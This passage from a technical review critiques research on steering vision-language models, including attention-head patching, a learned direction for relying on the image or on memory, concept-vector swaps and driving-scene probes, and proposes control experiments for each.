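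Lietzow and colleagues traced the effect of the two wordings to individual attention heads. They selected 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads in each model by how strongly patching them affected the answer, then zeroed the outputs of the heads that favored the patched-in answer. Between 68% and 96% of the correct answers to "usually" questions changed to the color in the picture, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the correct answers to "this" questions changed to the remembered color. They infer that models follow the picture by default and need these heads to answer from memory, which would explain why steering toward the picture is easier.

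The heads could just be carrying the word "usually" from the question to the last position. Removing them would then leave the model with a question about a strawberry and a picture of a blue one, and "blue" is the natural answer. Lietzow and colleagues concede that their result may partly reflect how the model routes the two prompts.

They ran two further checks. In the first, they kept the question fixed and compared a recolored picture with the original, which picked out many of the same heads. Heads that only read the word "usually" would not show up in this check, so at least some of them also handle the content of the picture. But removing the heads found this way changed up to 40.6% of the answers based on the picture, a much less lopsided result than the main one. The second check used pictures of different oddities, such as a cube-shaped watermelon or a snowplow clearing sand. It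 found most of the same heads, which suggests that they don't merely favor certain color words. However, this check still compared two wordings, and it used only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues, in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, inspected the scores of possible answers to find attention heads that mediate the conflict between the image and remembered facts. They could steer a model by intervening in those heads, so the balance between the two seems controllable without a vector made from "this" and "most". Their result doesn't show what Golovanevsky and colleagues' vector contains.

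The published results could be explained at least as well by the vector changing which question the model answers as by it changing how the model uses the picture. They are therefore weak evidence that the vector adjusts how much the model relies on the picture. The vector may still be useful for getting answers about the picture.

### Controls that would decide it

Lietzow and colleagues propose crossing the two questions with the two versions of each picture. A researcher would measure how much a head affects the answer in all four combinations, then test whether its effect in the conflicting case is larger than its separate responses to the wording and the picture would predict. This would rule out heads that respond to "usually" the same way whatever the picture shows.

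Comparing a red strawberry with a blue one would not settle whether the steering vector changes which question the model answers or how much it relies on the picture versus memory. If the vector swaps "What color is this strawberry?" with "What color are strawberries usually?", the answer stays "red" for the red strawberry but changes for the blue one. A vector that shifts the model's reliance between picture and memory would produce the same pattern.

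The two accounts make different predictions when the question names no category. A researcher could show the model the blue strawberry, ask "What color is the object in this picture?" and steer toward memory. If the vector turns "this" into "most", the question becomes one about most objects, which have no typical color, so the model is unlikely to answer "red". If the vector instead gives the picture's color less weight than what the model remembers about things it recognizes, "red" becomes likely. The researcher should first check that the model can name the fruit and that the vector works when the question names it, because otherwise an answer of "blue" would be hard to interpret.

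Longer answers would make it easier to tell which question a steered model answered. A model that writes "Most strawberries are red" has answered the question about strawberries in general, while one that writes "The strawberry in the picture is red" has misreported the picture. This wording would not prove which question the model answered, since the vector might alter the phrasing too. Prompts can also replace the contrast between "this" and "most" with explicit instructions to use or ignore the image, and Li and colleagues later tested models with such paired instructions.

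The vector may push the model toward bright colors, which needs a separate control. A researcher could build the vector from the unaltered pictures, where both wordings lead to the same color word, and apply it to the recolored ones. If it works as well as the original vector, a push toward particular colors is not needed to produce the effect. If it fails, the researcher could next test the original vector on pictures with the colors reversed, such as bright objects recolored brown, where a general preference for "blue" or "pink" would make the model's answers less likely to match the picture.

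## One learned direction for following or ignoring the image

Li and colleagues keep the question and image the same and vary only an added instruction, which tells the model either to consider only the image or to ignore it, whereas Golovanevsky and colleagues built their steering vector from two wordings of a question. Li and colleagues use these pairs to train a single direction in activation space, then set an activation's value along that direction instead of giving the instruction. Averaged over six models, steering produced the right preference both when following and when ignoring the image on 37.7% of test items, compared with 14.7% with the written instruction alone. The direction controls reliance on the image as a whole, so it can't be used to choose color over shape. Steering helped least with questions about number and weight.

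### Whether the evidence is lost or unused

Models can fail both to follow an image and to ignore it when instructed. A model told to answer only from a picture of a horse with an extra leg may still say that the horse has four legs. A model told to ignore a picture of a watermelon with a red rind may still say that the rind is red. Li and colleagues treat perception failure (the visual evidence is lost) and utilization failure (the evidence is present, but the model cannot use or ignore it on demand) as rival hypotheses. Lost evidence could explain the horse error but not the watermelon error, because a model that had lost the red could not report it.

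To test this, they tried to redraw the pictures from the model's activations. They ran each picture through a model with fixed weights and took the activations at the image tokens after the last layer. A small six-layer network converted these into input for SANA, an image generator. They trained the network and the generator only on ordinary photographs, so neither was trained to draw animals with the wrong number of legs. An extra leg in the reconstruction should therefore come from the activations.

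The test pictures showed altered animals, and all three models scored close to zero on them. Two annotators looked at each reconstruction and named the animal, its color and its number of legs. The leg count matched the altered picture in 93.4% of reconstructions for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and in 97.8% for both Qwen3.5 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. On smaller sets of 50 pictures each for color, size and weight, 92% to 98% of reconstructions preserved the altered fact. The reconstructions did not preserve fine texture well.

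This is good evidence that the image encoder and projector did not discard the extra leg. The picture comes before the question in these prompts, and each layer computes its image activations from those of the layer below. So any information the researchers can recover after the last layer was also present in the earlier layers, where later text positions could attend to it.

But the reconstruction only shows the legs, and the annotator counts them. A model's activations could encode five legs patch by patch without the model ever computing the number five. Similarly, when a picture shows a pencil outweighing a basketball on a balance, the annotator works out which object is heavier. Neither hypothesis fits well when the activations contain the evidence but the model has not turned it into an answer that it could follow or ignore.

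Two other preprints also suggest that models often fail to use visual abilities they have. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy on pictures that conflict with the model's prior by 27.2% for Qwen3-VL 235B and 15.1% for the 32B version. The examples helped little where the visual ability was weak. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports that sampling eight answers instead of one raised the chance of getting a correct one by 15 to 22 points. This is weaker evidence because extra tries also help a model that is guessing between two options.

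### WhatIfVis and paired accuracy

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, WhatIfVis, from 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge. The items cover color, count, size, weight and a mixed "spatial-temporal" group about what surrounds or characterizes a thing, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. Most pictures come from earlier collections, including the recolored and resized objects of Golovanevsky and colleagues. An image-editing model produced the rest, including all 67 weight pictures. For the pictures from earlier collections, two annotators had to agree that the question had one answer with the picture and a different answer without it.

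Each question appears once with "Consider only the image to answer the question" and once with "Ignore the image to answer the question." The prompt also supplies the start of the answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by", for the model to complete. This keeps the phrasing uniform but prevents the model from reasoning before it answers.

The main measure is paired accuracy, which Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, introduced for text models. An item counts only if the model is right under both instructions:

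paired accuracy = (1/N) Σ [right when told to use the image] × [right when told to ignore it]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all N items. A model that always follows the picture is right half the time, but its paired accuracy is 0.

Li and colleagues use two scorers. The exact-match scorer takes the most probable word at each step and compares the resulting text with the expected answer, so "emerald" fails if the expected answer is "green". The probability scorer compares only the probabilities of the two candidate answers. For an image of a purple sunflower, the model passes if "purple" is more probable than "yellow" when the model should use the image, and less probable when it should ignore the image. It can pass even if the word it would write is "brown". All the main results use this more lenient scorer.

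Under the probability scorer, a model that chose at random between the two answers for each prompt would have a paired accuracy of 25%. The untreated models scored only 14.7% because they usually kept the same preference whatever the instruction.

### Locating the layers and learning the direction

The original models followed both instructions too rarely to be useful for activation patching. Li and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the six models, two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, to follow them. They trained only on 1,136 spatial-temporal items and kept the other four attributes for testing.

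Li and colleagues then ran each fine-tuned model on the same picture and question under both instructions. They copied the attention outputs at the last position from one run into the other, trying different ranges of layers to find a band that flipped the answer. In Qwen3.5 9B, which has 32 layers, copying at layers 13 to 18 changed the image answer to the remembered one, and copying at layers 14 to 21 did the reverse. The corresponding bands in Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers, were 20 to 25 and 20 to 27. Li and colleagues describe the bands as narrow, though the widest, in Qwen3.5 4B, covers 12 of 32 layers. Copying the attention outputs of whole layers also can't show which attention heads matter, whereas the head-level interventions of Ortu and colleagues can.

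The next step follows Minder and colleagues. At the last layer of the band, Li and colleagues look for a single direction u, a vector of length 1, that carries the effect of the instruction. Any activation h splits into a part along u and a remainder. The part along u is Ph, where P = uuᵀ is a projection, and the remainder is (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. They take a target run t and a source run s that differ only in the instruction, and replace the target's part along u with the source's:

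h̃ = (I − P)hₜ + Phₛ

The rest of the network then runs as usual from h̃. Training adjusts only u, to maximize the probability of the source run's answer. For example, if the source run included the instruction to ignore the image, the patched run's answer should now be that the Eiffel Tower is surrounded by a cityscape.

Only the source activation's value along u, a single number, passes from the source run to the target run. One number can hardly specify "cityscape" for one item and "yellow" for another, so the rest of the network must supply the answer, and u acts more like a switch than a way of storing particular words.

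For steering, Li and colleagues drop the source run and set the value along u to a constant c:

h̃ = (I − P)h + cu

Clamping sets an activation's value along the learned direction to a constant, with one constant for "use the image" and another for "ignore it". As a toy example, let the direction be u = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation be h = (2, 1). The value of h along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part along u is (1.2, 1.6) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). Clamping to c = 6 gives (0.8, −0.6) + (3.6, 4.8) = (4.4, 4.2). Another activation, (5, 2.5), has a value of 5 along u, which clamping also sets to 6. Adding 4u to both activations instead would give values of 6 and 9. Clamping thus removes differences in the inputs' starting values along u, as in Cyberey and colleagues' method for text models.

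Li and colleagues learned u in the fine-tuned models but applied it to the models without fine-tuning. During steering, the prompt contained the picture and the question but no instruction.

### How many answers moved

Steering raised paired accuracy in all six models, with gains from 14.4 points (Qwen3.5 4B) to 34.8 points (Qwen2.5-VL 3B). Paired accuracy averaged 37.7% with steering, well below the 52.7% after fine-tuning. Under the exact-match scorer, the averages were 8.2% for the untreated models, 17.9% with steering and 35.9% after fine-tuning.

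A random direction, clamped at the same layers with the same constants, gave a paired accuracy of 5.9%. Li and colleagues infer that an untuned direction disrupts the model, because the untreated models scored 14.7%. That comparison is misleading because the untreated models had written instructions and the steered ones had none. Without instructions, a direction with no effect would produce two identical runs and a paired accuracy of 0. The random directions must therefore have changed some preferences, and they probably changed about as many the wrong way as the right way, since nothing ties either constant to the image. The learned direction scored 37.7%, and its lead over the random one was at least 28.5 points in every model, which is still strong evidence that it does something a random direction doesn't.

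Paired accuracy does not show what happened on the failed items. A model can prefer the image answer in both settings, prefer the remembered answer in both, or reverse them, choosing the remembered answer when it should use the image and the image answer when it should ignore it. Li and colleagues don't publish these shares, but simple arithmetic recovers them from the averages they do publish. Image-following accuracy is the share of items a model gets right when it should use the image, and prior-following accuracy is the share it gets right when it should ignore it. Adding the two counts every fully correct item twice and every reversed item not at all, so

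reversed items = paired accuracy − (image-following accuracy + prior-following accuracy − 100)

This is 14.7 − (45.7 + 68.9 − 100) = 0.1 for the untreated models and 37.7 − (54.7 + 77.6 − 100) = 5.4 for the steered models. The table's first three rows are published figures, and the last three are calculated from them.

| Share of items, average of six models | Untreated, with instruction | Steered, no instruction | Fine-tuned, with instruction |
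|---|---|---|---|
| Image-following accuracy | 45.7% | 54.7% | 62.5% |
| Prior-following accuracy | 68.9% | 77.6% | 88.4% |
| Paired accuracy | 14.7% | 37.7% | 52.7% |
| Image answer in both settings | 31.0% | 17.0% | 9.8% |
| Remembered answer in both settings | 54.2% | 39.9% | 35.7% |
| Reversed | 0.1% | 5.4% | 1.8% |

In the untreated models, written instructions almost never shifted the preference the wrong way, but they left it unchanged on about 85% of items. Steering reduced that share to about 57%, though about one in eight of the items it shifted went the wrong way. The published figures are rounded, so each calculated share could be off by one or two tenths of a percentage point.

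On about 5% of items, the setting meant to favor the image favored it less than the setting meant to suppress it. A direction that only turned reliance on the image up or down should produce almost no such reversals. The averages don't show whether they come from one model, one attribute or a few odd pictures. An intervention that only made preferences less stable would increase both correct and reversed items. Subtracting the reversed items from paired accuracy to account for this gives 14.6% before steering and 32.3% after, an improvement of 17.7 points instead of 23.0.

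### Why count and weight barely improved

The untreated models' scores differ greatly by attribute. WhatIfVis also pairs each picture with a sentence stating the same false fact, such as "The horse has 5 legs". Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with these sentences in place of the pictures.

| Attribute | Items in WhatIfVis | Untreated paired accuracy, picture | Untreated paired accuracy, sentence |
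|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 282 | 32.8% | 49.1% |
| Spatial-temporal | 1,537 | 20.8% | 50.0% |
| Size | 773 | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| Count | 390 | 2.8% | 60.4% |
| Weight | 67 | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The number of spatial-temporal items follows from the published total. The size scores follow from the overall averages, assuming that each average treats all attributes equally. If so, the count and weight attributes make up 40% of every average above, although they contribute only 15% of the items. The weight score is also very imprecise, since 0.5% of 67 items over six models is about two successes in 402 attempts.

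Fine-tuning on spatial-temporal items brought paired accuracy close to 80% on those items and on color, which the models had not trained on. Accuracy on count rose from near zero but stayed below that on color, size and spatial-temporal items, and accuracy on weight hardly changed. The gains from steering followed a similar order across categories.

The transfer to color makes a narrow explanation less likely, since a direction that had only picked up something about deserts and cityscapes would not help with purple sunflowers. The failure to transfer to count and weight is harder to reconcile with the claim that models have the evidence and merely fail to use it on demand. When a sentence supplied the number of legs, untreated models reached 60.4%, their best score for any attribute, so they could switch between a stated number and a remembered one reasonably well. With images, they seem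 to lack the number itself because they haven't counted the legs. An appendix to the paper comes close to this view, attributing the differences between attributes to visual access to the evidence rather than to the later decision.

Steering toward the image would then have nothing to select, because it can make a model answer "5" only if the model has already computed that number. Li and colleagues note that their benchmark excludes intermediate reasoning. A model that could first list the legs one by one might respond better to the same direction.

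### Pictures compared with sentences

Across all attributes, untreated paired accuracy was 43.4% with sentences and 14.7% with pictures. Almost all of the difference comes from following the evidence. Models followed a sentence on 73.9% of items and a picture on 45.7%, but ignored the two about equally well (69.5% and 68.9%). In every family, the bigger model had a larger gap between sentences and pictures. In Qwen3.5, the gap was 18.0 points for the 4B model and 55.8 for the 9B model.

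Li and colleagues treat the sentence results as an upper bound because a sentence states the false fact outright, so a model can follow it by copying a word. Minder and colleagues found that their text-only version worked best when the model could copy the answer from the context, so some of the advantage of sentences probably comes from copying.

A model may also follow pictures less often because it extracts weaker evidence from them, even if it gives that evidence full weight. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) fitted a model with separate terms for the strength of each source's evidence and for a bias toward text or image. They conclude that a vision-language model can follow the text even while weighting visual evidence more heavily. By that reasoning, the 28.2-point gap in following the evidence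 doesn't show that models undervalue pictures. For count and weight, weak visual evidence seems the more likely cause.

### What the direction controls

Li and colleagues learned the direction u in fine-tuned models, so they do not claim that the untreated models were steerable along it from the start. Fine-tuning may have created or strengthened it. The transfer shows a weaker but still interesting result, that the later layers of the untreated models already respond to this direction in a useful way. For text, Minder and colleagues make the bolder claim that such a direction is fundamental to how language models choose between context and memory. In a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, clamping their direction gave a paired accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same direction gave 73% in the model before fine-tuning. They scored answers by exact match, so the nearest figure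 for pictures is 17.9%, though on different questions.

The comparison with prompting gives steering an advantage. The direction was trained on labeled pairs, and Li and colleagues tuned the constants separately for each model on spatial-temporal validation items, while the written instructions had one fixed wording and no examples. When Minder and colleagues put ten worked examples in the prompt of their text model, paired accuracy rose to about 88%, nearly as high as after fine-tuning. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* also reports gains from worked examples with pictures, so a prompt with examples would be a fairer comparison. Steering a new model this way also requires fine-tuning it, repeating the patching search, training u and choosing two constants. The fine-tuned model scores higher than the steered one, so the practical reason to use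 the direction is that it leaves the original weights unchanged.

A response bias could also account for part of the result. In every WhatIfVis item, the picture supports the unusual answer and memory supports the typical one. A direction that favored unusual answers regardless of the picture would raise "purple" above "yellow" for a sunflower, and the probability scorer would count that as correct. The exact-match gain, from 8.2% to 17.9%, is harder to explain this way for color, because there are several unusual colors the model could give. For size and weight, the question names both candidates, so the bias could produce exact matches too. The random-direction test doesn't rule out this bias, because a random direction is unlikely to favor unusual answers.

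Testing with a picture of an ordinary yellow sunflower would help separate the two explanations. Steering toward the image should leave the answer at "yellow", while a preference for the unusual would push it toward another color. *Grounding on Request* (2026) uses this kind of change in both training and testing. It trains a model to follow the source the user selects, image or text, and tests whether the model still does so when the evidence changes.

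The objection that steering only changes which question the model answers applies here too. "How many legs does a horse have?" is most naturally a question about horses in general. With no instruction in the prompt, the steered model has to interpret the question, and u may only select between "horses" and "the horse shown". The paper calls the quantity encoded along u the "intent", which fits this explanation.

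The same direction is used for all five attributes, so they are not separate controls, and each item contains only one conflict with memory. Suppose a picture shows a blue strawberry larger than a dog, and a user wants the model to trust the picture about color but rely on memory about size. Clamping u toward the image would presumably favor the picture on both. The direction is even less suited to resolving a conflict between shape and texture, because both cues are in the picture and greater reliance on the whole image gives no reason to prefer either. To show control over a single attribute, researchers would need pictures with two conflicts at once and a direction that changes the answer to one question without changing the answer to the other.

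## Adding visual concepts to a model's activations

Researchers can also add a concept, such as the color blue or a fish, to a model's activations and check whether the model reports it. The direction that Li and colleagues learned shifts how much a model relies on the picture or its memory, whereas a concept vector can add content found in neither. Swapping one color for another in the image tokens changed 85% to 96% of answers about the colors of objects in photographs, and the models seem to have processed the new color as part of the picture. Deng and colleagues instead build their vectors from the last text position, just before the model answers. Their results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that the vector makes the model more likely to use words associated with the concept.

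### Turning a red flower blue

In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) start with drawings of a single colored shape on a white background. They run these through Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and record the image tokens as they leave the projector, before the language model processes them. For "red", they average the tokens that show red shapes and subtract the overall average, which removes what all the colors have in common, such as the presence of an object. Then they scale the result to length 1.

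To turn red into blue, they change every image token h to

h′ = h − (h·r)r + (h·r)b

where r and b are the vectors for red and blue, and h·r is the token's value along r. The formula has no steering strength, because the amount of red in the token sets the amount of blue that replaces it. As a toy example, let r = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 1). The value along r is 5, so the new token is (5, 1) − (5, 0) + (3, 4) = (3, 5). Its value along b has risen from 3.8 to 5.8. Its value along r has fallen only from 5 to 3, because the two vectors overlap and adding blue puts some of the red back.

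Savietto and colleagues argue that the swap mostly leaves unrelated content alone, since a token with no red does not change. But the token for a green leaf could have a negative value along r, in which case the swap would make it redder and less blue.

They tested the vectors on 60 photographs, ten for each of six colors. The model first had to name the object's color correctly in one word. They then swapped that color for each of the other five and asked again. In a separate example, Qwen described a red rose as blue in an open-ended description that was otherwise fluent and on topic.

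They also tried vectors taken from probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, here to detect whether a picture contains a given concept. Its learned weights form the vector. The table compares the two kinds of vector on three tasks.

| What they swapped | Source of the vector | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color, in photographs | Average | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
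| Color, in photographs | Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Color and shape together, in drawings | Average | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Color and shape together, in drawings | Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Shape, in photographs | Average | 19.7% | 1.1% | 25.8% |
| Shape, in photographs | Probe | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

The color probes detected colors in new drawings with at least 99.6% accuracy, but their directions were nearly useless for steering two of the three models. Savietto and colleagues think the probes learned shortcuts that separate the training pictures but play little part in the model's own computation. The form of the swap may also contribute. If activations vary only slightly along the probe's direction, the probe can still separate the colors, but h·r is small, so the swap barely changes the token's activation.

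The second task gives the best evidence that the swap changes the content of the picture. The researchers replaced, for example, a red square with a blue triangle in a drawing of many shapes. The swap counted as a success only if the model answered "no" when asked about the red square, "yes" for the blue triangle, and "yes" for a control object that shared neither color nor shape with them. Random answers would succeed 12.5% of the time. A vector that only raised the score of "yes" would fail because the model would still answer "yes" for the red square. However, the test has no questions about a blue square or a red triangle, so it can't show whether the model joins the new color to the new shape or just registers more blue and more triangles.

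Shape was much harder to change in photographs. In Qwen, swaps worked on 86% of attempts when the original shape was a star but only 1% when it was a square. Savietto and colleagues suggest that drawn shapes differ too much from real ones, such as a round pool or a triangular road sign. Another difficulty is that a patch of a photograph can show an object's color but rarely its whole outline, so applying the same change to every image token can alter the object's color more easily than its shape.

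Even the color result shows control only over which color the model reports. It doesn't show control over attribute reliance, because the swap doesn't test how much weight the model would give to color if color and shape pointed to different answers.

### Overlapping vectors and mistaken objects

The overlap between two vectors of length 1 is their cosine similarity, r·b, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the toy example it is 0.6. Savietto and colleagues measured this overlap for objects in all 36 combinations of six colors and six shapes. Two vectors overlapped more if their objects shared a color or a shape.

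They then showed the models drawings of 2 to 40 shapes and asked questions such as "Is there a purple heart in the image?" For each drawing, they found the object whose vector overlapped most with the vector for the purple heart. The models were less accurate when this overlap was greater. The correlation was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the purple heart was present and the models could miss it, and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent and they could wrongly report it.

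These correlations use averages over groups of drawings with similar overlap. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual drawings, so the relationship looks tighter than it would for single drawings. The overlap also largely reflects whether another object has the same color or shape, and a purple star would make a purple heart harder to find under almost any theory of visual search. To show that overlap causes the errors, researchers would have to change it inside the model without changing the drawing.

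A second task separates vector overlap from color resemblance a little better. The models had to choose which of 4 to 12 lettered squares was closest in color to a target. Savietto and colleagues measured confidence as the score of the chosen letter minus the average score of the others. Overlap between color vectors predicted this confidence with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance in hue. The two measures predicted the model's choice about equally well. Hue is a crude baseline because equal steps around the color wheel do not look equally different to people. A scale fitted to human vision might reduce some of the difference between the correlations.

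### Moving a pedestrian across the road

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) steer models' descriptions of traffic scenes. They use a driving simulator to produce pictures that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian walks on the left or right side of the road. They train probes on these pictures in six models, each with fewer than 4 billion parameters. To steer a model, they scale a probe's weights to length 1 and add the result to the activations while the model describes a picture.

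With this method, DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving, described a pedestrian as on the "right sidewalk" instead of the "left side of the road". Another model, VST-RL, said a truck's right blinker was lit instead of its left, and still described a red truck on a wet city street at night. Across the six models, steering succeeded for 87.8% to 100% of the pedestrian pictures and 76.6% to 100% of the blinker pictures. It failed to change which way the models said a pedestrian or bicycle was facing, which the probes also detected poorly.

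Steering counted as successful only if the rest of the description stayed accurate. It mostly did, but the published examples include some unintended changes. In one, the vector removed a person from the description but also changed a stop sign to a yield sign. In another, it doubled a traffic barrel, but the output included a pair of traffic cones instead.

The results for position are weaker evidence than they look from the percentages, because Theodoridis and colleagues tried five steering strengths on each picture and counted a success if any of them worked. If each strength independently flipped "left" to "right" 30% of the time by chance, about 83% of the pictures would count as successes. They report no comparison with a random direction. The generous success rule and the choice of strengths may also help explain why probe directions worked here but not in Savietto and colleagues'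 swaps.

The prompts also required the models to state the pedestrian's side or the lit blinker, so the vector only had to change one expected word. In the published examples, the researchers applied the vector at layer 27 to both the image tokens and the last token, which by then had gathered information about the scene. When asked directly which blinker was on, InternVL3.5 was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. It named the correct blinker in only 31 of 50 descriptions, and steering switched the named side in 26 of those 31. The direction can apparently change "left" to "right" even in a model that makes little use of the blinker when it answers.

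### Objects, styles, emotions and abstract concepts

Deng and colleagues tested a wider range of concepts in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families. They built each vector from 100 pairs of images by difference-in-means and added it to one layer at a time with a steering strength of 1. They had each model describe images, for 5,000 test samples in all. GPT-4o compared the descriptions with and without steering and judged whether the concept had appeared. The success rates below are for the best layer, averaged over the six models.

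| Category | Images with and without the concept | Prompt | Success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity, such as a cat | One photograph before and after someone edited the object out | "Describe the image concisely." | 0.587 | 0.395–0.647 |
| Visual style, such as cartoon | One picture with and without the style | "Describe the style of the image." | 0.257 | 0.118–0.562 |
| Emotion, such as disgust | Different pictures, with "contentment" as the contrast | "Describe the emotional atmosphere of the image." | 0.754 | 0.556–0.900 |
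| Abstract concept, such as justice | Different photographs, with the opposite concept as the contrast | "Describe the deep meaning of the image." | 0.253 | 0.160–0.360 |

The pairs are closely matched only for entities and styles. An emotion vector can also encode other differences between disgusting and peaceful scenes, and a vector for peace can encode doves as well as peace. The judge was also lenient. It accepted words "highly related" to the concept, and it could count steering as successful when the unsteered and steered descriptions both mentioned the concept.

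Deng and colleagues conclude that models store entities in a few layers and spread abstract concepts across many. They base this on a uniformity index (1 minus the Gini coefficient), which is close to 0 when success is concentrated in a few layers and 1 when all layers do equally well. The index averages 0.071 for entities and 0.429 for abstract concepts. But this gap nearly disappears under two other measures. When they calculate the index from the rise in the concept word's score, both look evenly spread (0.932 for entities and 0.942 for abstract concepts). When they use the similarity in meaning between the description and the concept, both look concentrated (0.024 and 0.038).

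The lenient judge alone could produce the contrast in success rates between abstract concepts and entities. Descriptions of an image's "deep meaning" often mention hope or strength even without steering, and the judge may count those mentions as successes at every layer. That would raise the success rate for abstract concepts and make it look more uniform across layers. Entities would get almost no such increase if the test images lack the object.

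### Why stronger steering can spoil the output

Deng and colleagues also varied the steering strength, and success improved as it rose from 0.1 to 1. At 5, success remained high when they added the vector in the middle layers but collapsed when they added it in the final ones, even though the score of the concept word kept rising. They suspect that such strong steering makes the model repeat itself or produce incoherent text.

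A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the vector for "cat" adds 3 to the score of "cat" for each unit of strength, and the model has written "The picture shows a". Without steering, "bowl" scores 8 and "cat" scores 6. A strength of 1 raises "cat" to 9, so the model writes "cat". At the next step, "on" scores 10 and the vector raises "cat" only from 2 to 5, so the sentence continues normally. With a strength of 5, "cat" reaches 17 at this second step, and the model writes "a cat cat". A useful strength is large enough to change which of the fitting words the model chooses, but too small to make it choose an ungrammatical one.

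The final layers are the most vulnerable because the model has little computation left to adapt the vector to the context. Many models also rescale the last activation to a standard length before computing the scores, so adding a very long vector shrinks everything else the activation encoded.

Logit Boost, the measure of word scores, makes the effect look even more dramatic because it raises e to the power of the change in score. For entities in Gemma3-4B, it peaked at 5.2 × 10²¹, which corresponds to a score increase of 50. But softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between words' scores, so adding 50 to every word's score would produce the same Logit Boost without changing any probability.

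Logit Boost is therefore a poor predictor of what the model will write. For abstract concepts in Gemma3-4B, it was below 1 even at its peak, meaning the concept word's score fell, yet the judge counted 30.4% of the descriptions as successes. The steered descriptions may have used related words, or they may have mentioned the concept without any help from steering.

### Subtracting a concept

Deng and colleagues tested whether a model needs the concept's direction to name an object by subtracting the vector while the model described an image containing that object. The model mentioned the object much less often, especially when they intervened in deeper layers. Yet the score of the object's name rose, with a Logit Boost of 10⁶ to 10⁸.

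They explain this as compensation, in which the image encoder keeps supplying evidence of the object through cross-attention and the model attends more to the image to recover what the subtraction removed. Cross-attention layers let text positions read image features outside the text sequence. Some vision-language models, such as Flamingo, have these layers, but the models in this experiment use the usual single sequence of image and text tokens, as Savietto and colleagues describe for the Qwen and Gemma families and Theodoridis and colleagues for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL comes closest to a continuing supply because it adds features from several encoder layers at more than one layer of the language model, but those features also join the same sequence.

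A modified version of the explanation could still be right. If the subtraction affects only the last token, the image tokens still encode the object, and later layers can retrieve it through self-attention. But the surge was largest in the deeper layers, where the model has the fewest attention steps left. It has none after the final layer, so it cannot compensate for a subtraction there. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they only inferred the mechanism from the model's behavior.

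The surge may instead be an artifact of the measure. A Logit Boost of 10⁶ to 10⁸ means the word's score rose by about 14 to 18. If subtracting the vector raised the scores of competing words by 20, the object's name would become less likely despite its higher score. Rescaling could cause this, since removing a large part of an activation and stretching the rest back to standard length can raise many scores at once. Comparing the score of the object's name with those of other words would test this explanation, and measuring attention to the image tokens would test the compensation account. The researchers would also need to subtract a random vector of the same length as a control, because any damage to a description reduces the number of objects it mentions.

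*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), also known as MMDiff, removes narrower directions. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to 0, so most entries of f are 0. Each column of W₂ is one direction. The method starts with an autoencoder for the original text-only language model, continues training it on the vision-language model, and looks for directions that changed and that respond to images. It then selects those most active in a given task. *MMDiff* reports that removing them reduced performance by an average of 12% on spatial tasks and 17% on reading text in images, in tests on two model families. These losses show that the model depends on the directions for the task, but not what the directions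 encode. A model that could no longer process the word "left" would also fail spatial questions, even if it could still locate objects.

### The auxiliary-line test

Many geometry problems become easier when an auxiliary line, such as the height of a triangle, is added to the diagram. Deng and colleagues used this to test whether steering affects reasoning. They took the activations for diagrams with auxiliary lines, subtracted those for the same diagrams without the lines, and added the resulting vector to the models' activations while they solved problems.

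The vector raised the scores of words for relations, such as "parallel" and "perpendicular", but not those of words for actions, such as "connect" and "extend", which tended to fall. In the three models tested, the share of solutions that explicitly constructed an auxiliary line peaked at 15.3%. The best model, Gemma3-27B, gained only 1.6% in accuracy, and none improved significantly. The researchers conclude that the models perceive auxiliary lines as fixed features of a diagram but do not treat them as steps toward a solution.

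The fall in action words would be expected if the vector accurately conveyed the lines, because the vector comes from diagrams in which the line is already drawn. A person looking at such a diagram would say that AD is perpendicular to BC, and would have no reason to say "connect A and D".

Averaging across problems removes the most useful information. One problem needs a height and another needs a line parallel to the base, so the average can convey that a diagram contains an extra line but hardly where it is, which would be of little use even to a perfect reasoner. A fairer test would build a separate vector for each problem. It would first check how much accuracy improves when the model sees the diagram with the line drawn, because there is no reason to expect a vector that imitates the line to help if the line itself doesn't.

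The vector may instead mainly promote words associated with annotated diagrams. "Perpendicular" is more likely in a description of a diagram that shows a height, so the vector could raise the word's score without making the model represent any line. The word scores are as consistent with this explanation as with a change in perception. The experiment therefore shows that this vector didn't improve the solutions, but it provides little evidence about whether a gap between perception and reasoning is the cause.

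### Changed perception or promoted words

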